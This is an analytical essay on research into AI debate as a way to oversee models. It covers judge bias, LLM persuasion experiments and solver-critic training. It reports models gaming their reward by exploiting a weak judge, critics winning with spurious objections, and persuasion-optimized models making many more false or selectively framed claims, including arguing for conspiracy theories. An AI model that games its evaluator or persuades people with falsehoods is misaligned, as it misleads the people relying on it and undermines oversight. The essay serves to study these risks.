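Carro and colleagues take this consistency to mean that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. They may be right, but an open-minded judge would produce the same numbers if one side had the better case. By the standard of reflective equilibrium, surviving 12 different debates, each judged twice with the order of the arguments swapped, might even count in a verdict's favor. The researchers didn't ask the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for its opinion before the debates, so the experiment cannot show whether it reached its conclusion through the debates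 or started with it.

### Harder to lie, or easier to agree?

Carro and colleagues conclude that their findings support the premise of debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. On this reading, models won less often when arguing against their own beliefs because insincere arguments are harder to make and easier to refute.

Two of their own results don't fit this account well. Consultants had the same advantage when they argued for what they believed, although nobody was there to refute them, so refutation can't be the whole explanation. And if arguing against one's beliefs were hard, those arguments should have been worse, but GPT-5-chat judged them better. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which a rater might mistake for quality, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI. Clarity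 and relevance are not the same as soundness, but something other than the qualities GPT-5-chat measured must have made the believed side win.

A simpler explanation is that the debaters and the judge have the same opinions. Developers train models on overlapping text and reward them for similar behaviour. The four debaters seem to have agreed on most of the questions, since Carro and colleagues could sort the dilemmas by the moral norm that the models as a group put first. For instance, the models chose obeying the law over keeping a promise in every dilemma where the two conflicted. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, has the same priorities, a debater arguing for its own belief is also arguing for the judge's. As with disputed facts, the judge's prior belief then decides any debate in which the arguments are about equally strong.

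This could account for a large effect. Suppose all four debaters believe the same side of each question, and this is also the side the judge usually picks. The believed side would then win 84.5% of the simultaneous debates. By the rating formula from the story debates, that is a gap of nearly 300 points, even if every model argued equally well for both sides. Having the debaters swap sides does not remove this gap, because the believed side stays the same whoever defends it.

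Besides shared opinion, there is another possible explanation. If much of the question set is one-sided, the believed side may have better reasons behind it. Someone who thinks refusing a bribe is right would call that a truth advantage and find the result encouraging for debate.

The imaginary judge may also have distorted the results. When a debater argued against its belief, the imaginary judge it addressed was sympathetic. The debater might have praised revenge to please the vigilante, which would not have impressed a judge instructed to be objective.

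As in the story debates, models trained to be honest may also have put less effort into arguing for the side they disagreed with. Irving and Askell foresaw this problem in experiments with human debaters. People may lie badly because they dislike lying or lack practice, so a win for the honest side is little evidence of how a debater without those limits would perform. If lower effort held the models back, training them to win could eliminate the advantage of sincerity.

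### What would tell the explanations apart

The believed side and the judge's favourite side need to differ, which requires debaters who disagree with each other. Suppose debater P believes that the teacher should report the student and debater Q believes that the teacher should let it go. Each argues both sides against the same opponent. These invented win rates show what to expect if only sincerity matters and if only the side matters:

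| Side argued | P, if sincerity matters | Q, if sincerity matters | P, if the side matters | Q, if the side matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the student | 60% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Let it go | 40% | 60% | 30% | 30% |

The test result is how much better P does when arguing for reporting than for letting it go, minus the same difference for Q. This is 20 − (−20) = 40 percentage points if sincerity matters, and 40 − 40 = 0 if only the side matters. The subtraction removes any advantage P has over Q in general skill and any advantage one side has with this judge. A result well above zero would support Carro and colleagues, though it would not show whether insincere arguments are intrinsically weaker or the models just try less hard when making them. Their data are public, so a small version of this test may be possible on any of the 145 questions that divided the four models.

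A result near zero would not show why the judge prefers one side. To find out, researchers could record judges' opinions in advance, then show the same transcripts to some who lean each way. If the winning side changes with the judge, prior opinion explains the verdicts, but if judges who started on opposite sides reach the same verdict, the arguments probably explain it.

Some designs make this comparison impossible. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) had two copies of a model argue opposing views to persuade a third, neutral copy. This design suits their purpose of testing how firmly a model's biases hold, but because the debaters and judge are all copies of the same model, their opinions overlap as much as possible.

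### Human audiences and the side they were already on

People also favour debaters who share their views. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, studied debate.org, a website where members debated in writing and other members voted on who had done better. Many users listed their political and religious views on their profiles. The researchers collected 67,315 debates and nearly 200,000 votes, and tried to predict individual votes.

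One study of political debates between a conservative and a liberal looked at voters who identified as one or the other. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 50.9% of the time. A statistical model using features of the debaters' language, such as politeness, rhetorical questions and signs of cited evidence, was right 59.6% of the time. A model using only whether the voter's ideology matched each debater's was right 80.4% of the time, and adding the language features raised this only to 81.8%.

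The comparison is somewhat biased against the arguments. The language features count words and phrases, and don't measure whether an argument is sound. A prediction based only on the text must also be the same for every voter in a debate. Voters who read the same debate often disagreed, so even a perfect reading of the text could have predicted at most 75.4% of the votes.

Ideology was a much weaker predictor in a second test, on religious topics. Durmus and Cardie counted only voters whose stance on the question had changed after the debate, and predicted which debater had convinced them. Matching religious views gave 65.4% accuracy, the same as language features and not far above the 56.1% baseline. Shared beliefs may mostly affect which debater people favor and have less influence on who changes their minds, but this is only a guess, because the two tests also differ in topic and in the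 kind of belief.

The debaters' records matter more for a whole audience. In *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* (2019), Durmus and Cardie predicted the overall winner of 1,635 longer debates from the same site. Predictions based on each debater's past win rate were 65.8% accurate, compared with 62.5% for similarity to the audience and 60.3% for language. Using all of the information together gave 71.4%. Past success presumably reflects some skill, though it could also reflect a habit of defending popular positions.

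*Winning on the Merits* (2017) concludes that winning sides in debates used stronger arguments. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues studied 118 formal debates before live audiences and predicted the winners with 74% accuracy when they modelled both content and linguistic style, compared with 66% from style alone. However, their model infers an argument's strength partly from which side won, so "stronger" here means more persuasive to that audience, and the model cannot show that the audience was right to be persuaded.

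### Putting the same debates before a model

In November 2026, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues returned to the debate.org archive in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They showed 5,376 political and economic debates to language models from the Qwen and Llama families. When a model saw both sides, it preferred left-wing debaters in 61% of the comparisons that included one and right-wing debaters in 33%. The models chose the same winner as debate.org members only 56.9% of the time. If the members and the models were both choosing the better argument, they should have agreed more often.

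Left-wing debaters may have argued for conclusions that the models already accepted. To check, Elbouanani and colleagues generated new debaters who defended the same position for different reasons. One might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and another because it is state overreach. In this test, the researchers measured how often a model accepted the debater's argument. Models accepted arguments for progressive positions 68% of the time and for conservative ones 27%. The debaters' reasons also mattered. For conservative positions, models accepted arguments from debaters with left-wing values 37% of the time and from those with radical right-wing values 11%.

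The shared-opinion explanation may therefore need to include shared values as well as shared conclusions, since a judge who resists a position can still be moved by an argument for it that appeals to the judge's own values. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports a result consistent with this. Models debated moral decisions using different personas, and those on the authoritarian right persuaded poorly. These personas also appealed more to credibility and authority, so their style of argument could explain the result instead of their views.

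Elbouanani and colleagues then ran an experiment close to changing the judge while keeping the debaters the same. They took political text from 52,304 articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose political content leans further right than Wikipedia's. For each of two Qwen models, they trained one copy on the Wikipedia text and another on the Grokipedia text, then repeated the controlled conversations.

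| Model | Left-wing advantage after Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.6 points | 0.1 points |

The figures are the percentage-point difference between how often the model accepted arguments from left-wing and right-wing debaters, after adjusting for other characteristics. Additional reading was enough to remove the advantage. These were conversations with a model, not formal debates before a judge, and they do not show Claude 3.5 Haiku's position on cheating students. But they show that a model's training can determine whose arguments persuade it on value questions. Debaters trained to persuade the Wikipedia version would have a reason to argue differently from those trained to persuade the Grokipedia version, and win rates could rise for both.

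## Persuasion and factual accuracy on policy questions

In experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far models moved people's opinions on policy and how accurate the models' claims were. Selecting and prompting models for persuasion made them more persuasive but made their claims less accurate. These conversations involved only one persuader, whereas a debate would include an opponent who could expose the false claims. The little evidence on this suggests that correction can work, but it comes from easier conditions than a debate would offer.

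### Selecting replies that persuade

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and used 19 models, which newer models have since surpassed. Participants discussed a political stance with a model for about nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues then measured agreement with the stance on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the participants' average with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

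To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model, a model that scores another model's outputs, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations. It predicted, from the exchange so far, how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in a later experiment), and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This is close to the best-of-N sampling in the story debates, except that the scores were based on what had moved real people.

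This selection made two open Llama models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, shifted opinion by about 9 points, up from about 6, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points of persuasion on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were so similar that the reward model's choice made little difference.

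The choice of prompt had a larger effect on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts, including ones for storytelling and for appeals to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive prompt was an instruction to present many high-quality facts and pieces of evidence. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But with this prompt, only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts.

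That model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. If it went from 10 claims at 78% accuracy to 25 at 62%, the number of accurate claims rose from about 8 to about 15, so only about half of the additional claims were accurate. The model may have run out of facts it could state reliably and kept making claims.

Some changes did not involve this trade-off. Among models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training a model to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points, with no clear gain in persuasion. Accuracy fell when the researchers selected replies for their effect on listeners or asked the model for many facts. Training debaters to win would also select replies for their effect on listeners, and could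 lead debaters to fill their replies with facts.

### Seven times as many false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a model designed for maximum persuasion would do. They used machine learning to find the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, training and personalization should have been most persuasive, then looked at what had happened in them. The last two rows of this table follow from multiplying the rows above:

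| Per conversation | Average | Most persuasive setup |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |
| Accurate claims | about 4.7 | about 15.5 |

The number of false claims grew about sevenfold because the models made four times as many claims and nearly twice the share of them were false. This figure is approximate because it multiplies averages, and accuracy may vary with the length of the conversation. Listeners also heard three times as many accurate claims, so it is unclear whether they ended up better or worse informed.

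In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes the findings as good news for human rationality, because evidence and argument persuaded people. That is a fair reading of why the models succeeded, but responding to evidence protects people from error only if they can tell good evidence from bad. In the most persuasive setup, a listener would have had to spot six or seven false claims among 22.

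To produce the accuracy figures, GPT-4o extracted the claims, and a version with web search rated each from 0 to 100, with anything above 50 counting as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. That is good enough for comparing large groups of conversations, but the sample came from only one version of GPT-4o, and the rating of any single claim could easily be wrong.

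### Do false claims persuade better?

False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, or they might be a by-product of packing more claims into a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. One of their tests fits an equation across all the versions of the experiment:

opinion change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (false claims)

The coefficient b measures how much any claim adds to persuasion, and c measures how much more a false claim adds. The estimate of c was not reliably above zero in any of the three studies, so they don't show that false claims are especially persuasive.

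If c is zero, a false claim is worth as much to the persuader as a true one, so false claims can still be useful. Comparing the eight prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim is associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the 6.6 false claims in the most persuasive setup would account for about 2 of its 15.9 points, and a persuader that removed them without adding true claims in their place would do slightly worse.

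In a second test, researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of false claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, and persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which could be chance. The test is weak because the instruction added only about half a false claim to a conversation with 20 claims. Even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, the effect on persuasion would be very hard to detect.

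The number of claims does not fully explain the reward model's effect either. The reward model added 1.15 claims to the Llama models' conversations. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about a third of a point of the 2.32 points it added. It must also have been selecting for something else, such as better-chosen claims or a more agreeable manner.

The by-product explanation also requires plenty of true evidence for the position, which usually exists for policies but not for conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against theories that people were unsure about, 91% of which were false. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it could say anything, but by only 4.55 points when its instructions required accurate arguments. Part of the drop came from conversations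 in which it failed to argue for the theory. When it did argue as instructed, it kept 64% of its effect. The accuracy requirement made no clear difference when it argued against the theories.

A ban on false claims hurts the side with little true evidence. On many policy questions, it might hurt neither side much, and would then improve the debate without changing who wins. Falsehood itself may also help a side persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) links misleading statements and flattery to persuasive success on science and logic questions with known answers.

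### AI against elite human debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the role of volume more directly, in experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026. They recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose by vote the ten British policy stances they would argue for, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned bonuses for persuading well. Each then chatted by text with listeners, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

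The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral conversation. The AI models moved it by 4.6 points more, averaged over three experiments, and by 6.0 points more in the debaters' own experiment. To try to close the gap, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. They also made the AI write about as briefly and as slowly as the debaters.

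| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI with output limits | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

Coaching did not clearly improve the debaters' performance, since their gain of 1 point could be chance. Limiting the AI's output removed its advantage over the coached debaters and reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

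Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they made fewer than five after coaching. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose or explained it better. The limits also changed the AI's speed and the length of its explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of claims.

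Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) got similarly mixed results in *Just the Facts*, which tested why conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning greatly reduced its effect, but telling it to be concise, which roughly halved the length of its replies, did not. This conflicts less than it seems to with the experiment with the debaters, where persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Cutting the claims to a third reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, so halving them would reduce it by about 2.6 points, or a fifth of the total. Costello, Pennycook and Rand chose groups large enough to detect a treatment losing half its effect, so they could easily have missed a loss of a fifth.

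Debate formats already limit length, but the number of claims may not fall in proportion. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, with roughly two claims per 100 words. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words, with more than three claims per 100. At that density, a debater with three turns of 150 words, as in the story debates, could make about 15 claims. The limits would still apply to both sides, so neither could win just by writing more.

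### One persuader and one listener

In these experiments, the persuader has no opponent, as in consultancy, where Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive models made judges less accurate. Listeners can object, but they seem to do so less with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person had written them. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw little point in trying to change it.

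A change of opinion also differs from a verdict, since people can move a long way toward a policy and still oppose it. In a debate, two equally persuasive models might move the judge in opposite directions and cancel out, so results for one persuader cannot predict the winner. The 2025 experiments used a politically balanced set of stances, and people on average moved toward whichever stance the model had to defend, so persuading people in this setting is not evidence that the policy is good.

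Many of the changes were also short-lived. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed listeners again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with an AI in a survey moved policy views by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), far more than eight weeks of covert persuasion did. These limits matter less for debate, because the judge pays close attention and decides at once. But if the correct verdict is the one a judge would keep after more thought, changes of opinion that mostly fade within a year are a poor substitute for it.

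Scoring claims for accuracy does not identify the better policy either. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes a *Nature* study in which models argued for political candidates, each in a separate chat. Models supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims, although they had the same instructions as the others. The cause could be the models' training or the arguments they had learned for each side. Either way, a voter would not learn which candidate would govern better. Fact-checking can show that a debater argued badly for a policy, but someone else might have argued for it well.

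### Would an opponent correct the false claims?

An opponent with the same knowledge could often recognize a false claim, but would also need a reason to correct it. Suppose that 30% of a debater's 15 claims are false, about the rate in the most persuasive setup. At 40 words per correction, correcting all the false ones would take 180 of the opponent's 450 words. The opponent could instead use each 40 words to make one or two new claims. If a correction only cancels the claim it answers, the opponent might do just as well by ignoring the false claim and making new ones, and both sides would then compete to make the most claims. Correcting is clearly worthwhile only if a debater loses more when a false claim is exposed than it gained by making the claim.

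Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that a correction can undo the effect of a misleading conversation with an AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues followed each misleading conversation with a second one, in which another copy of the model rebutted the false claims. With a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points in the first conversation and fell by 19.2 in the second, ending about 6 points below where it started. With the standard version, it ended about 3 points below. In a later study, corrections did not undo the effect of conversations that had argued *against* a conspiracy theory, so the second conversation did not simply reverse whatever came before.

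The correcting model had several advantages that a debater would lack. The researchers had told participants that the first model had misled them. The first model could not reply, and the correcting model had no false position to defend. In a debate, the dishonest side can answer the correction and accuse the honest side of lying too. The judge has to decide which side to believe, and the listeners in the policy experiments were very bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

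Debaters might also find it easier to attack each other's motives. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), warning people that a chatbot was politically biased reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 of the British policy stances from the earlier experiments. Showing people the chatbot's exact instructions to persuade them reduced its estimated effect by at least 2 points on every stance, while a simple label made little difference. A debate judge already knows that both sides are trying to win, which may provide some of the same protection. But this suspicion applies to true and false claims alike, so a debater who encourages it can gain votes without making the verdict more accurate.

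### Experiments with both sides present

Several recent experiments have put both sides of a policy question in the same conversation, but no single experiment has optimized the debaters to win, checked their claims, and also measured what their audience decided.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ordinary political argument. Americans argued about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling with an AI that took the other side. Those who defended their own view moved toward the AI's position more than people who wrote an essay for their own view without an AI, so having to answer the AI's arguments did not stop people from being persuaded. Zhu and colleagues did not check the AI's claims, so the movement could reflect good evidence, false evidence or both.

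In *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026), AI debaters argued both sides of 20 questions, including whether Japan should charge for ambulances, as Japanese rap battles. The six viewers changed their stance in 63 of 120 cases, mostly by small steps, and no response that began as "undecided" stayed that way. Opposing arguments can evidently shift people's views without cancelling out, though six people are too few to show how often. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) has a larger collection of 192 debates between left-wing and right-wing speakers on British policy, including some between people and models. It rates the debates for logic and by subjective evaluation, but does not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

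Models may give more weight to the quality of arguments when they read both sides of a debate. When Elbouanani and colleagues put both debaters in one conversation, models favoured expert and moderately competent debaters over incompetent ones. This preference was less evident when the models read one debater at a time. The debaters' political orientation still predicted the models' preferences better than their competence did.

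On factual questions, people can benefit from hearing both sides, as Carro and colleagues found with little-known technologies. People who see only the outcome of a debate may not benefit in the same way. *Beyond Detection* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents debate whether a claim is true and people then read an explanation of the result. The explanations helped people when the system was right. When the system accepted a false claim despite the debate, people who read the explanation were more likely to believe the claim and share it.

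A debate could mislead the judge even if every false claim were corrected. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues separately analyzed the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. Belief still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two studies without a truth requirement, and by 5.1 points in the study with one. The models could select suggestive facts and leave out the context, which is known as paltering. Checking each claim would not reveal the omission, as with the bus fares, but an opponent could supply the missing context.

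## What happens to the advantage of truth as debaters get better

An opponent can expose a false claim, but training debaters to win also makes the opponent better at misleading the judge. In the story debates, the rating gap between the correct and incorrect sides widened as the debaters improved. But those debaters were far weaker than current models, and most had no training in debate. Debate becomes safer with more capable models if the gap keeps widening, but if it closes, the judge can't use a debate between very capable models to tell which side is correct.

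### Two predictions

The optimistic prediction is that skill helps the debater defending the true answer more, because a true answer fits all the evidence. A better debater keeps finding support for it, while a debater defending a false answer runs out. The pessimistic prediction is that skill helps both sides until each case seems as strong to the judge as any case could, and the judge can no longer tell them apart.

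A made-up example shows how hard it can be to tell which prediction is coming true. Suppose there are ten good points for the right answer and four plausible ones for the wrong answer. Suppose also that a debater's skill is the share of these points it finds. One judge can weigh any number of points, and another can weigh at most four per side.

| Share of points found | Right side | Wrong side | Lead with the unlimited judge | Lead with the limited judge |
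|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

A researcher who tested only the debaters in the top two rows would see truth's advantage grow with either judge. The early results on stories could reflect a similarly limited range of debaters.

Michael and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their own success with human debaters. The dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies, in which case the judges' high accuracy came partly from those debaters' mistakes. Theorists have worried about obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that an honest opponent cannot find the faulty one. Carro and colleagues list a debate protocol from 2025 that is meant to limit such arguments.

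In their 2024 tests on nine sets of questions, Kenton and colleagues found that picking the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not clearly raise the judge's accuracy, so skill seemed to help both sides about equally. They called this a mildly negative sign for training, though choosing among four arguments applies very little optimization pressure.

### Training a solver against a critic

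Kenton and colleagues applied much more training pressure in experiments published in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, which newer models have long since overtaken, on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. The model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and stayed fixed during training.

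The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained the solver with the judge but no critic. They also trained it directly on the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit.

To measure the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the actual correctness of the solutions:

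MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions that the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP counts the wrong solutions it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects. An MCC of 1 means that every verdict is correct, and 0 means that the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. These three invented judges each see 100 solutions, of which 70 are right:

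| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Credulous | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Harsh | 14 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.17 | 41% | 0.12 |

If a solver made the careful judge behave like the credulous one, its reward would rise by 0.21 even though it solved no more problems. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task.

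Without a critic, this is what happened. The solver's reward kept rising, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a later decline more important. They estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The upper limit comes from only one run. When there was a critic, they also used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch, so slower training could explain part of the difference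 in how long the judge stayed reliable.

As the players improved, the judge kept its ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones but did not get better at it, although the optimistic prediction implies that it would. Neither prediction describes this result well. Over this amount of training, skill seems to have helped the two sides about equally.

### Is the truth easier to argue for?

Other experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest that being right was the easier way to win. When they instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and the solver eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as one with normal instructions. This also happened without a critic, so it is evidence about mathematics and this judge more than about debate. Training also overrode honest instructions. A critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway,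 because confirming them brought it almost no reward.

A test on the critic alone is less encouraging. The researchers froze the solver and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for labelling them right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or too hard to change. The optimistic prediction assumes that a debater with the right answer can convince the judge of it. This was difficult here even in mathematics, where a debater can show its working.

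More rounds of debate can partly make up for a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With only a critic, this judge was less reliable than the normal one, but letting the solver write a rebuttal brought its accuracy close to the normal judge's level. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had found no benefit from extra rounds with untrained debaters, and suggested that this might change if training taught models to use the extra rounds.

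### Critics that win too much

The good results depended on limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic came to win on almost every problem, and Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that accuracy collapsed. They now think a critic will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. But a short limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle flaw, so the judge may miss out on good critiques.

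Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics under a weaker judge. That solver became more accurate too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and this exploitation of the judge got worse during training.

A solver can improve even as its judge gets worse, as the harsh judge in the table shows. That judge is right only 41% of the time, less often than a coin flip, but it accepts 20% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A right solution therefore earns twice as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the solver still has an incentive to find it.

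Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the problems. Wells and colleagues' starting model could already solve nearly all of the problems they used, so they limited the length of its reasoning to make the task harder. The two projects also differ in their models and other details, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. But there is a general reason to expect trouble when most solutions are right, because more of the critic's possible reward then depends on misleading the judge. If the solver is right 75% of the time, a critic that objects only to wrong solutions can win at most 25% of the exchanges before a perfect judge. If the solver is right 95% of the time, this limit falls to 5%, and the critic can win more only by persuading the judge to reject correct solutions.

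Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. That works if the aim is to produce a better solver. But someone who reads a debate to decide whether to abolish bus fares relies on the debate itself, and would be misled by a critic that wins with spurious objections.

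It is unclear how much of the benefit of adding a critic comes from the critic's skill. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, used best-of-N sampling to optimize the solver and the critic separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker model, acting as judge, scored every combination. On programming problems, when the researchers chose solutions by the judge's score alone, the solver's win rate rose and its accuracy fell. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but picking the most effective of ten critiques was no better, within the margin of error, than using one at random.

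That seems to conflict with preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The amount of optimization pressure on the solver may explain the difference. A solver that trains for many steps has time to learn what an unchanging critic overlooks, whereas best-of-N sampling can only choose among solutions the model would already write. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main tests, too few to detect a small benefit from better critiques.

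### Not knowing when to stop

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose and then fell during training, while its reward kept rising. A developer who has the true answers can save copies of the model along the way and keep the most accurate one, but the reward alone does not show which copy that is.

Machine-learning researchers usually guard against misleading scores by testing a model on questions set aside from training, but this would not have helped here. When Kenton and colleagues trained on the true answers, the model's reward was much higher on the problems it had practised than on new ones. With an AI judge, the difference was much smaller. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, so a habit that exploits those errors carries over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. The evolved debate prompts in the story experiments also scored about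 equally well on old and new questions. That may not be evidence in favour of optimizing for persuasion, because a trick that works on the judge can generalize too.

The win rate in a debate is even less informative. The rewards of the solver and the critic always add up to one, so their win rates can stay flat while both players change what they do. To see whether the players were still learning, Kenton and colleagues matched each one against earlier and later versions of its opponent. The solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic after about 25%. A developer can use these matches to see when the players have stopped getting better at beating each other, but not whether they got better by being right.

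Kenton and colleagues argue that debate makes the stopping problem less serious, because a developer who trains for too long loses little if accuracy stays near its peak. Their results support this for mathematics, but they could check accuracy while working out which rules kept the game balanced. A developer without an answer key would notice a critic that won every time, but would find it much harder to notice that a judge had become moderately unreliable, since the win rate might look normal.

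Value questions pose a different problem. Suppose a developer trains debaters on dilemmas like the one about the cheating student, with a judge who cares a great deal about rules. The debaters' scores against older versions of themselves might rise because they have found better moral reasons, or because they have learned to present every option as the one that follows the rules. The curve may have no peak, because people disagree about what it should measure. Kenton and colleagues expect a model judge to be considerably worse at separating sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones in such cases. They think the most important open question about their result is whether it transfers to questions without checkable answers.

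### Human and AI persuaders

Another way to study the effect of skill is to compare people with language models. In November 2026, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reported four experiments in which people answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had told the advisor which answer to defend.

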